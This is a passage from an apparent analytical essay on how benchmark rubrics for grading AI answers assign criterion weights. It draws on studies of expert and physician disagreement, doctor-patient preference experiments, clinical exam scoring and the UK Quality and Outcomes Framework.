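| ProfBench | 4 | No negative points | Researchers, one number per level |
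| ResearcherBench | 3 | No negative points | Annotator |

In a rubric without negative points, an error lowers the score only if it prevents the answer from meeting a criterion. ProfBench's criteria often require a specific result, such as a pH within 0.05 of 9.05, which a wrong calculation would miss. A harmful recommendation added to an otherwise complete report would not lower the score unless a criterion required its absence.

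The weights in the ibuprofen rubric depend heavily on the scale. An author following the prompt from *Rubrics as Rewards* would rate naming the risk and listing warning signs as essential, at 5 points each. Suggesting an alternative painkiller would be important, at 3 points. Explaining the mechanism and being brief would be optional, at 2 points each, and telling the user to stop the prescribed drug would be a pitfall, at −2.

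| Answer | Prompt's points | Training weights |
|---|---|---|
| Long, safe | 15/17 (0.88) | 3.9/4.2 (0.93) |
| Short, safe | 10/17 (0.59) | 2.9/4.2 (0.69) |
| Complete, but tells the user to stop the drug | 15/17 (0.88) | 3.3/4.2 (0.79) |

Under the prompt's points, the dangerous answer ties with the long, safe one because bad advice about a prescription loses as many points as long-windedness. The training weights give those two different scores, but the dangerous answer still scores higher than the short, safe one. The author could do better by rewriting the fault as an essential safety check, such as "tells the user to keep taking the prescribed drug", which would be worth 5 points. Rewording would not help the second ibuprofen author, who wanted brevity to count as much as naming the risk, because brevity is optional under the prompt and can earn at most 2 points.

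A designer can also choose to penalize errors heavily. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, awards 6 points for passing one safety criterion and deducts 5 for failing it, a difference of 11. It deducts only 1 point for failing a formatting criterion. The stated purpose is to stop a well-formatted but clinically dangerous answer from scoring well. The benchmark's expert-written reference answers averaged 94 words, while the models' answers typically ran to 200 to 500. This suggests that clinicians give brevity more weight than many rubrics do, although the experts may simply have been short of time.

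### What remains for the specialist to decide

WHBench applies the same 23 criteria and point values to every question, so its specialists can't change a criterion's weight for a particular question. In *Xpertbench* (2026), by contrast, experts use their professional judgment to give each criterion between 1 and 10 points, with no preset distribution, though a language model drafts the rubric first.

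In ProfBench, specialists rated the importance of each criterion, and researchers decided how many points each rating was worth. The specialists rated 23.4% of criteria critical, 49.8% major, 23.9% minor and 2.9% additional. The researchers scored these ratings 4, 3, 2 and 1, which gives critical criteria 32% of all points. Scores of 10, 5, 2 and 1 would have given them 44%. The small role of style, however, seems to come from the specialists, since only 3.0% of their criteria concern it. Most of those deal with formatting. Some enforce a word limit set by the user, which doesn't necessarily show that the specialists value brevity itself.

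Instructions also differ in what a weight should measure. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and professional research tasks, annotators weighted each criterion by its importance for fulfilling the user's request. The clinicians in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) weighted criteria by clinical importance and the harm an error could do, regardless of how long an answer was likely to be. These standards can produce different weights. A user who asks only for the maximum dose of a painkiller hasn't requested a warning about liver damage, so the warning might get a low weight under the first standard and a high one under the second.

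Rubric authors rarely have to justify the weights they assign. ProfBench required them to justify each criterion in writing, but Wang and colleagues don't mention requiring a reason for its importance rating, and *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench's weights for lacking a transparent rationale. Without a stated reason, a reader can't tell whether 9 points reflect the harm of an omission, the wording of a severity level or the author's habit of using high numbers.

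Instructions also cannot show how authors applied them. Scale Labs, the company's research site, describes PRBench's scale as designed to penalize harmful or incorrect advice, yet the liquidity rubric contains no negative criteria. Two of its criteria are labeled "important" but have weights of 8 and 9, which belong to the level above. The score uses only the weights, so these labels did not affect it. LifeSearch's design allows such mismatches. Its annotators label each criterion "must have" or "nice to have" and separately choose a weight between 0 and 1, and only the weight enters the score.

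A more consequential case appears in the sample legal rubric, for a question about how best to defend, before trial, a client charged with felony wiretapping for filming a police officer in New Hampshire. The lawyer who wrote the rubric classed mentioning defences such as suppression of evidence, the right to a speedy trial or the statute of limitations as critically detrimental, which deducts 8 to 10 points. PRBench reserves that level for severe errors, so the lawyer may have thought these suggestions would seriously mislead the client. Another lawyer could call them irrelevant tangents and deduct 1 to 3 points.

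## How far experts disagree on weights

To find out whether other lawyers would deduct as much for those wiretapping defences, someone who hadn't seen the first set of weights would have to choose a second. Second sets are rare, and the most direct evidence covers 60 rubrics, for which a language model gave the second opinion.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 rubrics that human experts wrote and weighted. Half come from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work such as audits and reports, and half from Terminal-Bench, which gives AI agents tasks on a computer's command line. For each task, a simulated panel of five experts voted on whether each criterion was essential, and the researchers checked whether the criteria with the most votes also carried the most points.

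### Weights compared with votes

The votes for a criterion give its content validity ratio, a measure that C. H. Lawshe introduced in 1975 for deciding which items belong in a test:

content validity ratio = (essential votes − half the panel) ÷ (half the panel)

The ratio is +1 if everyone calls the criterion essential, −1 if nobody does and 0 if the panel splits evenly. A panel of five can produce only six values: +1, +0.6, +0.2, −0.2, −0.6 and −1.

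Ordering calibration is the rank correlation between these ratios and the absolute values of the weights. It is near +1 when criteria with more votes almost always carry more points, near 0 when votes and points are unrelated, and negative when criteria with more votes tend to carry fewer points.

The average was +0.195 across 48 rubrics, which is clearly above zero but low. The measure is undefined for the other 12 because the panel gave every criterion in each the same number of votes. For comparison, the two ibuprofen authors' weights have a rank correlation of 0.34, and those authors ranked the long and short answers in opposite orders.

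Ten of the 48 rubrics had a negative rank correlation, and Aich and colleagues describe these as weighting their criteria backwards. Chance could explain most of them. In another of their experiments, deleting half the criteria removed an average of 7.3 per rubric, so a typical rubric has about 15. With 15 criteria, chance alone would give the correlations a standard deviation of about 0.27, close to the 0.30 or so observed across the 48 rubrics. If every rubric had the same true correlation of 0.195, about 11 of the 48 would still come out negative. The ten may therefore be the low end of generally weak agreement, and a negative correlation is poor evidence that any one rubric is badly weighted.

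### The cost of failing an essential criterion

Aich and colleagues also measure failure score retention, the share of the score that an answer keeps if it fails one essential criterion and meets all the others. They use the essential criterion with the fewest points, so the measure gives the worst case.

One example is a memo on whether to freeze a project for outside review. A badly weighted rubric gives 5 points for the correct filename, 5 for reporting an error figure, 5 for clear headings and only 1 for recommending the freeze. A memo that gets only the recommendation wrong scores 15 of 16 points, or 94%. A better rubric gives 5 points for the recommendation, 3 for the error figure and 1 for the filename, so the same memo scores 4 of 9, or 44%.

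Retention averaged 0.950 across the 60 expert-written rubrics, but long rubrics have high retention almost regardless of their weights. Fifteen equally weighted criteria would give 0.93. If ten criteria are essential, the lightest of them can't carry more than a tenth of the points, so a response that misses only that one keeps at least 0.9 of the score under any weighting. Threshold scoring can prevent a response from scoring this high after missing an essential criterion, but changing the weights can't.

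To test their measures, the researchers moved points from essential to inessential criteria in rubrics for 35 tasks. Moving up to a quarter of the points lowered the average ordering calibration from +0.19 to −0.52. The wording of the criteria stayed the same, and 16 of 17 other measures of rubric quality didn't change. A review of the criteria alone, such as the one behind PRBench's 93.9% agreement, could miss this kind of fault. The experiment is weaker evidence about the panel, because the researchers used the panel's own votes to decide which criteria were essential.

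### What a simulated panel can establish

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI language model, played all five members of the panel. It read the task instructions, wrote a one-line profile of each expert and then voted as each one. For a review of how ambulance crews handled suspected heart attacks, the profiles were a medical director, a paramedic who checks cardiac care, a cardiologist, a compliance officer and a documentation auditor.

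The profiles cover different specialisms, but the same model cast all five votes from nearly identical prompts. The votes probably share the model's mistakes, so unanimity among the five means less than it would among five people. The +0.195 therefore measures agreement between human authors and one language model. A low value could mean that the author chose poor weights, that the model misunderstood the job, or that both rankings are defensible, and the data can't show which. Aich and colleagues repeated part of their work with three models from Anthropic and Google. They tested how the average vote falls when the wording of the criteria is damaged, but didn't repeat the comparison with the authors' weights.

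The votes are also a coarse measure of importance. Two criteria can both receive five votes even if one deserves 10 points and the other 4. Criteria that most of the panel called essential carried 83.5% of the points on average, so many of the differences in the authors' weights were probably between essential criteria, and the votes are little help in checking those. This would lower the correlation even if the authors had weighted everything well.

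### Physicians' verdicts on HealthBench

Real physicians have disagreed on a large scale in HealthBench, though about grades rather than weights. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 grades that OpenAI released, which came from 186 physicians. Each grade records whether an answer met one of 34 consensus criteria. The grades cover 29,511 pairs of answer and criterion, which the study calls cases, and usually two physicians graded each case.

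The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would disagree on about 35%. Corrected for chance, the physicians' agreement is roughly 0.38 on the scale of Cohen's kappa, well below the 0.589 that PRBench's experts reached on a similar task.

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance in the grades by source. Differences in how strict the physicians were overall accounted for 2.4%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in how often they marked criteria as met. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, since some are harder to meet than others. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to the individual case.

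Only part of that 81.8% is disagreement. The statistical model has no term for the answer itself, so the remainder also includes differences between a good answer that both physicians pass and a bad one that both fail. Pairs of physicians split about 22% of the time, which suggests that roughly 58 of the 81.8 points come from physicians disagreeing about the same answer, and the other 23 or so from differences between answers they agreed on. Replacing a few unusually strict or lenient physicians would barely reduce disagreement, since removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the overall rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

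One cause that did stand out was missing information. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had separately classified the kind of uncertainty in the conversation:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians split | Odds of a split, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only true medical ambiguity | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear phrasing | 28.0% | 2.55 |

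Physicians were no more likely to disagree on questions that medicine hasn't settled. They may find it easy to agree that an answer acknowledges the uncertainty, whereas when facts are missing, each may imagine a different patient. But these categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

Missing context might well affect weights too. Someone who asks about ibuprofen and a blood-pressure tablet could be a healthy 45-year-old or an 80-year-old with failing kidneys. A rubric author with the second patient in mind would have good reason to give warning signs more points. Nobody appears to have tested this, but stating the patient's age and medical history in the question would be an easy way to remove this source of disagreement.

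### Why verdicts can't reveal weights

Two physicians can agree on which criteria an answer meets and still score it very differently because their weights differ, as the two ibuprofen authors do with the long answer. Two authors can also give brevity the same 8 points but disagree about whether a 200-word answer is short.

Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that the grades they analysed are met-or-not-met labels, not point weights. The grades also don't cover the criteria physicians wrote for individual conversations.

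Researchers could infer physicians' weights instead of asking for them if the physicians had also given each answer an overall mark. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, did something similar with a university chemistry exam. They knew each student's total mark and which criteria the student had met, but not the points per criterion, so they used regression to find the weights that best explained the totals. For three of the four questions, these weights were close to whole numbers and explained at least 98.5% of the variance in the marks. Those markers were following a points scheme, so weights would explain physicians' overall impressions less well. The same method could still show whether one physician's marks depend more on brevity and another's on warnings.

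### Verdicts on heavy and light criteria

Rao and Callison-Burch used ResearcherBench's expert-written rubrics to test whether judge models are most consistent on the most important criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each judged reports from three AI research systems against all 931 criteria.

| Points for the criterion | Pairs of verdicts | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
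| 1 (nice to have) | 990 | 74.2% | 0.477 |
| 2 (supporting) | 1,422 | 80.9% | 0.566 |
| 3 (core) | 381 | 80.8% | 0.532 |

The judges agreed least on the lightest criteria, but they agreed no more on core criteria than on supporting ones. On reports from Google's Gemini DeepResearch, which both judges scored highest on average, agreement fell from a kappa of 0.417 to 0.314 as the points rose.

A disagreement over a 3-point criterion changes the score three times as much as one over a 1-point criterion. Core criteria accounted for 12% of the judges' disagreements but 22% of the disputed points. If an author gives a criterion more weight, vague wording in it can therefore change the score more, even if every expert agrees that the criterion deserves the extra points.

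### Two clinicians, two rubrics

No published study appears to have measured how closely specialists agree when they independently weight the same criteria in an AI rubric. The closest is *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), in which pairs of clinicians independently wrote whole rubrics. The study tested Hyperscribe, a program that turns recorded medical consultations into patient chart entries. Its maker, Canvas Medical, funded the study.

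For each of 823 cases, two clinicians from a group of 20 each wrote a weighted rubric. A judge model then scored the same ten notes per case with both rubrics, and the researchers compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Across seven versions of Hyperscribe, the median tau ranged from 0.38 to 0.57. Ignoring ties, this is equivalent to the two rubrics ranking 69% to 79% of pairs of notes in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

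Agreement was lowest for the last three versions, whose notes were better. The median score had risen from about 84% to about 95%, so the notes differed less in quality.

These figures don't measure agreement on weights alone, because the two clinicians also chose different criteria. Parts of the procedure probably raised agreement. Clinicians could start from a pre-filled draft, and the company accepted a rubric only if its author's favorite note always scored above their least favorite across three scoring runs. Of the 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed.

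Shah and colleagues report agreement only between the rankings, but the same data could be used to compare weights directly. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating information already in the chart, so each case has two independent sets of weights for nearly the same pair of criteria. Comparing each weight as a share of its rubric's total would show, across hundreds of cases, how far two clinicians differ on the value of completeness relative to avoiding repetition.

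### Ratings of harm

Physicians agree much more closely when they rate how appropriate or harmful a medical action is. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built from real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. The benchmark lists 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Physicians supplied 12,747 ratings, three per action, of how far the benefit outweighed the harm and how severe the harm of a wrong choice could be. These ratings work much like points, because severe errors count more than mild ones in the benchmark's main score.

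On actions classed as appropriate or inappropriate, the raters were within two points of one another 95.5% of the time. This is the strongest sign that specialists can agree on something like a weight, but the measure is generous because it omits the actions in between, where disagreement is likely to be greatest. A two-point gap also covers a quarter of the range on the standard 1-to-9 version of the rating scale.

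The physicians also rated each action separately, so they never had to decide how much brevity is worth compared with another warning. High agreement on harm would support large weights for safety criteria, but it would not settle the dispute between the two ibuprofen authors.

### Checklists that end in consensus

Medical educators have long weighted checklists in groups, and some start with independent judgments. *Development of a checklist for evaluating psychiatric reports* describes a Delphi process, in which experts answer in rounds and receive feedback between rounds. Participants gave each item points, with a maximum of 50, and a working group discussed the results until it reached a consensus. *Evaluation of the eOSCE for testing clinical skills* describes practical exams at a veterinary school, where staff rated each checklist item from 1 to 3, first individually and then together.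 In a suturing test, holding the instruments correctly earned 1 point, placing the knots beside the wound 2, and keeping everything sterile 3.

Both methods produce a single agreed weight, which hides how far apart the first opinions were. A consensus of 2 might come from three people who all said 2 or from three who said 1, 2 and 3. AI rubric projects could use the same procedure and publish the first round of weights, which would require little more than a second and third specialist's time.

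Large expert panels already exist, but they have not measured how far experts disagree on weights. *L2-Bench*, a benchmark for language teaching, uses weights from −10 to +10. Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) had 221 practitioners rate its tasks and criteria, and the criteria averaged 4.18 out of 5 for adequacy. As with PRBench, that score is little evidence of whether the practitioners would have chosen the same points.

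A direct test could have specialists judge which of two criteria matters more, without assigning points. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with a language model. The model compares every pair of criteria twice, once in each order, and a preference counts only if it is the same both times. A formula then converts the preferences into weights and measures how badly the preferences contradict one another, as when the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

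Human specialists would need the same check, because some of the disagreement between two experts may come from each being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked twice at the same breast biopsies and, for one borderline diagnosis, agreed with themselves only 53% of the time. Nobody seems to know how often a rubric author would give a criterion the same points a month later. A rubric with twelve criteria has 66 pairs, too many to compare for every conversation in a large benchmark, but a few specialists could compare them for a sample of conversations.

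## Whether professions, patients and countries rank priorities differently

Averaging the weights of enough specialists cancels most of their random disagreement, but it can't remove a priority that the whole profession shares. If doctors value warnings more than patients do, averaging the weights of a hundred doctors instead of two will give a more precise estimate of doctors' priorities but won't bring it closer to patients' priorities.

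To find out whether groups rank priorities differently, researchers need each group to weigh the same things against one another. PRBench's lawyers and finance experts weighted different questions under partly different categories, so their points can't show whether the two professions' priorities differ. Health researchers have compared how doctors and patients weigh the same things, but mostly for treatments and how care is delivered, not for written answers.

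### How choices reveal weights

Researchers usually measure these priorities with a discrete choice experiment. Participants choose repeatedly between options that differ in several attributes. Researchers then use a statistical model to estimate the weights that best explain those choices, rather than asking participants to state them.

Wang, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health*, ran a choice experiment with 957 women at a hospital in Hebei, China. The imaginary chatbots varied in accuracy (60% to 100%), monthly fee (0 to 20 yuan) and four other attributes, including how easy their answers were to understand. There were 3,200 possible combinations, so the researchers selected 25. Each woman saw a few pairs and picked one chatbot or neither from each pair.

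The model gives every chatbot a value, which is the sum of the weights for its features, and assumes that

probability of choosing A = e^(value of A) ÷ (e^(value of A) + e^(value of B) + e^(value of neither))

For example, if A's value is 0.94 higher than B's, about 72% of the women who pick A or B should pick A. The estimated weights, each measured from a baseline level, were as follows.

| Feature | Weight | Extra monthly fee the women would accept |
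|---|---|---|
| Very practical information | 1.085 | 11.5 yuan |
| 100% accuracy | 0.940 | 9.9 yuan |
| Very easy to understand | 0.907 | 9.6 yuan |
| Covers knowledge of diseases | 0.752 | 7.9 yuan |
| Each yuan of monthly fee | −0.095 | |

The last column is each weight divided by 0.095. These women valued ease of understanding almost as much as accuracy. The second ibuprofen author had a similar view, giving brevity and the main risk 8 points each. But as with the car ratings, the weight for accuracy depends on its range, which here is 60% to 100%.

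The published results also seem to contain an error in how ranges were handled. Wang and colleagues report that practical information accounts for 28% of the total influence on choices and accuracy for 24%, out of weights that add up to 3.858. The four merits in the table make up 3.684 of that, which leaves 0.174 for the fee and the one remaining attribute. Yet removing a 20-yuan fee is worth 20 × 0.095 = 1.9, more than any merit. The calculation apparently used the weight of a single yuan instead of the full 20-yuan range. With the full range, the fee has the most influence, at about a third of the total.

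As with rubric points, only the ratios between a group's weights show its priorities. People who choose less consistently get smaller weights on everything, so the sizes of two groups' weights can't be compared directly. If doctors' weights for survival and convenience are 1.2 and 0.6 and patients' are 0.6 and 0.3, both groups make the same trade-off, but the patients' choices are less consistent.

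### Doctors and patients

*Is there concordance between patient and physicians for aspects of treatment*, a conference poster by Harrison, Milbers and colleagues (2016), reviewed 38 papers from 15 countries that gave patients and health professionals the same choice experiment. Some papers compared the groups in more than one way, for a total of 44 comparisons. Four found agreement, 12 found disagreement and 28 found a mixture. Nineteen of the 44 compared the sizes of the weights by eye, without allowing for differences in consistency, so some of the reported disagreement may be noise of the kind just described.

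Harrison and colleagues sorted 230 attributes into structure (such as staff and facilities), process (how care is delivered) and outcome (what happens to the patient's health). Patients ranked process higher than professionals did. Professionals ranked structure higher than patients did, and apparently outcome too, although the poster's text prints "process" for both groups. In an AI answer, clarity and tone are closest to process, and avoiding harm is closest to outcome. If the pattern carries over, rubrics written by doctors will give clarity and tone fewer points than patients would. This is very uncertain, because the review estimated the ranks crudely and the experiments were about health care, not text.

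*Conjoint analyses of patients' preferences for primary care*, a systematic review, lists the amount of information and the depth of explanation among the things patients favour in a consultation, so patients may not want short answers.

Two groups can also agree on a ranking and still disagree about weights. The review *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) includes a study that asked physicians and patients how much of their remaining life expectancy they would give up to avoid various bowel cancer treatments. Both groups most wanted to avoid abdominoperineal resection, an operation that leaves a permanent stoma, but physicians would have given up 14.3% to avoid it and patients 34.0%. Patients would also have given up 1.6 to 2.5 times as much as physicians to avoid each of the other four treatments. Physicians and patients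 writing a rubric for a question about bowel cancer might therefore choose the same criteria and rank them in the same order, but patients would give roughly twice as many points, relative to survival, to telling the user about alternatives to the operation. In another study, however, physicians were willing to trade slightly more than patients to have keyhole surgery instead of open surgery.

Comparisons between professionals and patients also depend on which question the professionals were answering. About half of the papers in the poster gave the two groups different instructions. Some researchers ask doctors to predict what patients want, as Mühlbacher, Stoll and colleagues (2013) did in *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy*. Harrison and colleagues call this a "preference diagnosis" and cite evidence that professionals wrongly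 believe they are good at it.

Rubric authors face the same ambiguity. A doctor who gives brevity 2 points may be making a medical judgment or guessing that patients don't mind long answers. A survey of patients could correct the guess, but if doctors and patients actually have different values, someone would still have to decide whose values the rubric should follow.

### Differences within a group

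The difference between two groups' averages is a poor guide to the views of any one member. Suppose doctors would give brevity 4 points on average and patients 6, with a standard deviation of 3 points in each group. If opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen doctor would give brevity more points than a randomly chosen patient about a third of the time. Replacing one doctor with one patient would then be an unreliable way to bring in the patients' view.

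Most of the experiments Harrison and colleagues reviewed looked for variation within the groups, usually by age, sex or similar characteristics. Only one used latent class analysis, which sorts people by how they chose, so it can identify a doctor who chooses like a typical patient.

Evidence from physicians suggests that priorities vary widely within a single profession. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 US-based physicians 50 dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will or discharge them. Each option promoted some of four values (autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoiding harm and justice) at the expense of others. They then estimated the weight each physician gave to each value, using a model much like the one used in choice experiments. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians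 chose the same option.

The physicians' priorities differed from one another about as much as those of 12 language models, most of them from different companies. Some of that spread must be noise, since each physician made only 50 yes-or-no choices, and for 14 of the 25 the weights were statistically indistinguishable from equal ones. The weights also depend on how the dilemmas are labelled. When other physicians relabelled which values each option served, the full order of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models. Still, physicians disagreed this much even in a panel recruited mainly through US academic medical centres, so "the medical view" of how to weigh caution against a patient's wishes looks like an average over people who disagree.

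### Studies of AI answers

Doctors within one speciality also disagree about whether completeness or brevity matters more. In *Preferences of Chinese Dermatologists for Large Language Model Responses* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 1,247 dermatologists rated five qualities of an AI answer and could call only one "very important". Accuracy got 635 of those ratings. The doctors who chose comprehensiveness or conciseness were almost evenly divided, with 50 for comprehensiveness and 41 for conciseness.

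The survey also found that dermatologists in primary hospitals, the lowest tier, were more likely than those elsewhere to put traceable sources first. This finding may depend on only eight or nine dermatologists. The statistical test evidently left out accuracy, and only 170 people chose one of the other four qualities. Eight or nine of them would have worked in primary hospitals if the proportion was the same as in the whole sample, 5%.

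The dermatologists' choices didn't obviously match their stated priorities. When shown five models' answers on treatment, 656 preferred ChatGPT-4o's and 264 preferred that of Kimi, a Chinese model. Expert reviewers had found Kimi strong on accuracy, completeness and logic, and it was the only model that cited sources. Yang and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's shorter, more fluent answers were easier to read in an online survey. Doctors' stated ratings may therefore understate how much readability affects their choices.

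The women in Hebei can't be compared with the dermatologists, because the two groups judged different attributes by different methods. Other studies come close to the right design. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, varied the accuracy, tone and disclaimers of chatbot answers, but their 115 participants judged them as users, with no matching panel of clinicians. In a survey reported in Psychiatric News' *Clinicians, Patients May Differ on Treatment Option Priorities* (2016), nearly 1,000 adults with experience of depression and 250 clinicians rated which information matters most when choosing a treatment. This closely resembles weighting a rubric, but the survey covered information in general rather than the answer to a particular question.

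None of these studies asked patients and professionals to weigh completeness, warnings, length and tone against one another in the same AI answers. An experiment could do this by showing both groups pairs of answers to the ibuprofen question that differ only in those respects. It could also include more than one profession. Fifer, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Alignment of preferences in the treatment of multiple myeloma*, recruited doctors, nurses, patients and carers, which makes it possible to separate doctors' priorities from those of clinical staff in general. For legal questions, the matching groups would be lawyers, paralegals and clients.

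### National practice and liability

Most comparisons between countries have involved too few people or addressed a different question. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026) had 52 physicians rank answers by two AI models and a human doctor, but their result for Europe comes from one physician.

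The data behind *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) look more promising. At least 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries gave over 376,000 ratings of answers on qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness, and made 26,804 choices between pairs of answers. A researcher who knew each clinician's country could estimate how much each quality contributed to the choices made there. This would give national weights without asking clinicians to assign points.

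The most direct evidence about HealthBench itself comes from Japan. In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge how well the benchmark suits Japanese medicine. It classed 82.1% of the conversations as directly applicable, but only 39.1% of what the paper calls rubric criteria. The second figure probably overstates the mismatch, because the model seems to have given one verdict per rubric rather than one per criterion. The counts behind the figure add up to exactly 5,000, the number of conversations, whereas HealthBench has over 48,000 criteria. A single foreign phone number could therefore have led the model to class a whole rubric as needing changes.

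A later project, *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), let doctors change the points. Five Japanese specialists adapted 79 consultations, and two other physicians reviewed each one. Of the 1,012 criteria that appear in both the machine-translated and the adapted version, 772 have different wording and 14 have different points.

One case about chest pain shows why the two figures are so far apart. The translated rubric gave 9 points for telling the user to call a Brazilian emergency number, and none of 54 answers from 18 models earned them. When the rubric used the Japanese number, 119, instead, 48 of the 54 answers earned the points, with no change in how much importance was given to calling an ambulance.

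Even the 14 changes don't all reflect differences in national priorities. Hisada and colleagues found errors in the original rubrics, including 8 points deducted for desirable first-aid advice, and one rubric that both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication. In the conversations that stayed the same, when a criterion's points changed, the verdict on whether an answer met it also changed for 51.8% of the answers. Points alone shouldn't affect that verdict, so the physicians had probably rewritten or reversed many of these criteria as well.

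This is weak evidence that Japanese doctors would have chosen the same points as HealthBench. The specialists started from the existing weights, and the language model that drafted the changes had instructions to leave them alone. The budget allowed a specialist 30 minutes per consultation, or a little over two minutes per criterion, to check the medicine, the wording and the points. Under those conditions, a specialist could leave a 7 in place just because it didn't look wrong. A fair test would hide the original points and ask Japanese doctors to assign their own.

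Fear of liability could also make weights differ between countries. Patients may sue a doctor for leaving out a warning but are unlikely to sue over a few extra sentences, so doctors in countries where malpractice suits are common might learn to value warnings beyond their benefit to the reader. Rubric authors don't face that risk for a model's answer, but they may keep the habit. The comparisons above can't separate this effect from concern for patients, because none of them varied the legal risk. Researchers could ask doctors who work under different malpractice rules to weight the same warnings, or ask one group to weight a rubric first for a letter they would sign and then for an anonymous leaflet.

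Doctors' beliefs can also vary a good deal within one legal system. Chandak and colleagues cite a study by Cutler and others (2019) in which physicians' beliefs about appropriate treatment predicted regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences or financial incentives did. A rubric by an American author may therefore reflect regional habits as much as national ones.

### Points negotiated by a profession

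Since 2004 the United Kingdom's Quality and Outcomes Framework has paid general practices for points they earn by meeting indicators, such as the share of patients with diabetes who get a flu vaccination. The National Health Service agreed the interventions with the British Medical Association, the doctors' professional body and union. The 2004 version had 76 clinical indicators worth 550 points in total, and each point was worth £75 to an average practice.

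In this case, the points can be checked against estimates of health benefit. Fleetcroft, Steel and colleagues (2012), in *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain*, found such estimates for 28 indicators, which accounted for 41% of the payments. The table converts some of their 2004 figures from pounds to points. It also shows how many lives would be saved in one year in an average practice if every patient with the condition received the care.

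| Indicator | Points | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination in diabetes | 3 | 4.1 |
| Flu vaccination in heart disease | 7 | 4.0 |
| Treatment of high blood pressure | 56 | 3.1 |
| Blood pressure control in diabetes | 17 | 0.9 |
| Blood pressure control in heart disease | 19 | 0.7 |

The last indicator earned 37 times as many points per life saved as the first. The rank correlation between the lives saved by a one-point rise in performance and the payment for that rise was 0.22 in the 2004 version (22 indicators) and −0.03 in the 2006 version (19 indicators). Correlations with quality-adjusted life years, which count both length and quality of life, were higher, at 0.43 and 0.37, but none of the four correlations was statistically significant. An earlier study of six interventions also found no match between payment and benefit.

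The non-significant results support a weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests. With 22 indicators, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.42 to be significant. The 0.43 correlation for life years came from only nine indicators, which raises the threshold to about 0.7. The flu estimates also rest on weaker evidence than randomised trials. The analysis could therefore have missed a moderate link between points and benefit, though it probably would not have missed a strong link between points and lives saved.

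Doctors can reasonably reply that the points were never meant to measure benefit alone. The contract's stated aim was to reward practices for "the volume and quality of the work done". A flu vaccination takes one short visit, while controlling blood pressure takes repeated checks and changes of medication. If practices were paid only for lives saved, they would lose money on laborious care. Fleetcroft and colleagues accept that the relationship between pay and health benefit needn't be linear, and they didn't count the cost of providing the treatments. They still expected some positive relationship, and they worried that practices would shift towards well-paid work that does little for health.

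Only part of that reply applies to AI rubrics. Workload is a poor reason for points there, because a model doesn't need compensation for writing a difficult paragraph, and a long answer takes more of the reader's time. Professional duty is a better reason. A lawyer may owe a client a disclosure that rarely changes the outcome, and a doctor may owe a patient a warning about a very rare side effect. An author who gives such a criterion 8 points may be reflecting that duty rather than overestimating the criterion's benefit, but readers can't tell which from the points unless the reason is recorded.

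After criticism of the framework's value for money, the government began using cost-effectiveness evidence to revise it. Fleetcroft and colleagues point out that this evidence was used to choose the indicators but not to set the size of the payments.

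## Whether different weights change the ranking

Poorly chosen weights can still put the same answer first as better ones would. If every reasonable set of weights does so, disagreements between rubric authors about the weights make little practical difference. Researchers can test this by recalculating the scores with other weights while keeping the performances and verdicts fixed. Examiners in medicine were doing this long before anyone graded language models with rubrics.

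### Clinical examinations

In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move between stations and perform a task at each, such as questioning an actor who plays a patient. An examiner or the actor marks a checklist. Its items work like rubric criteria, and experts often decide how many points each is worth.

The largest of these studies used the Step 2 Clinical Skills exam, then part of medical licensing in the United States. Kahraman, Clauser and Margolis (2008), in *A comparison of alternative item weighting strategies on the data gathering component*, re-scored the checklists of 21,140 examinees with five sets of weights: the expert weights in use at the time, equal weights, and three sets from statistical models. They concluded that the expert weights were useful. According to Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, expert-weighted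 scores were more closely related to examinees' clinical knowledge and the quality of their written notes than equally weighted scores were. But regression weights did better than expert weights on these measures and on reliability, which is how consistent the scores would be if candidates took a similar exam again. With so many examinees, the regression probably had far more than the 15 to 20 cases per variable that Dawes thought fitted weights need.

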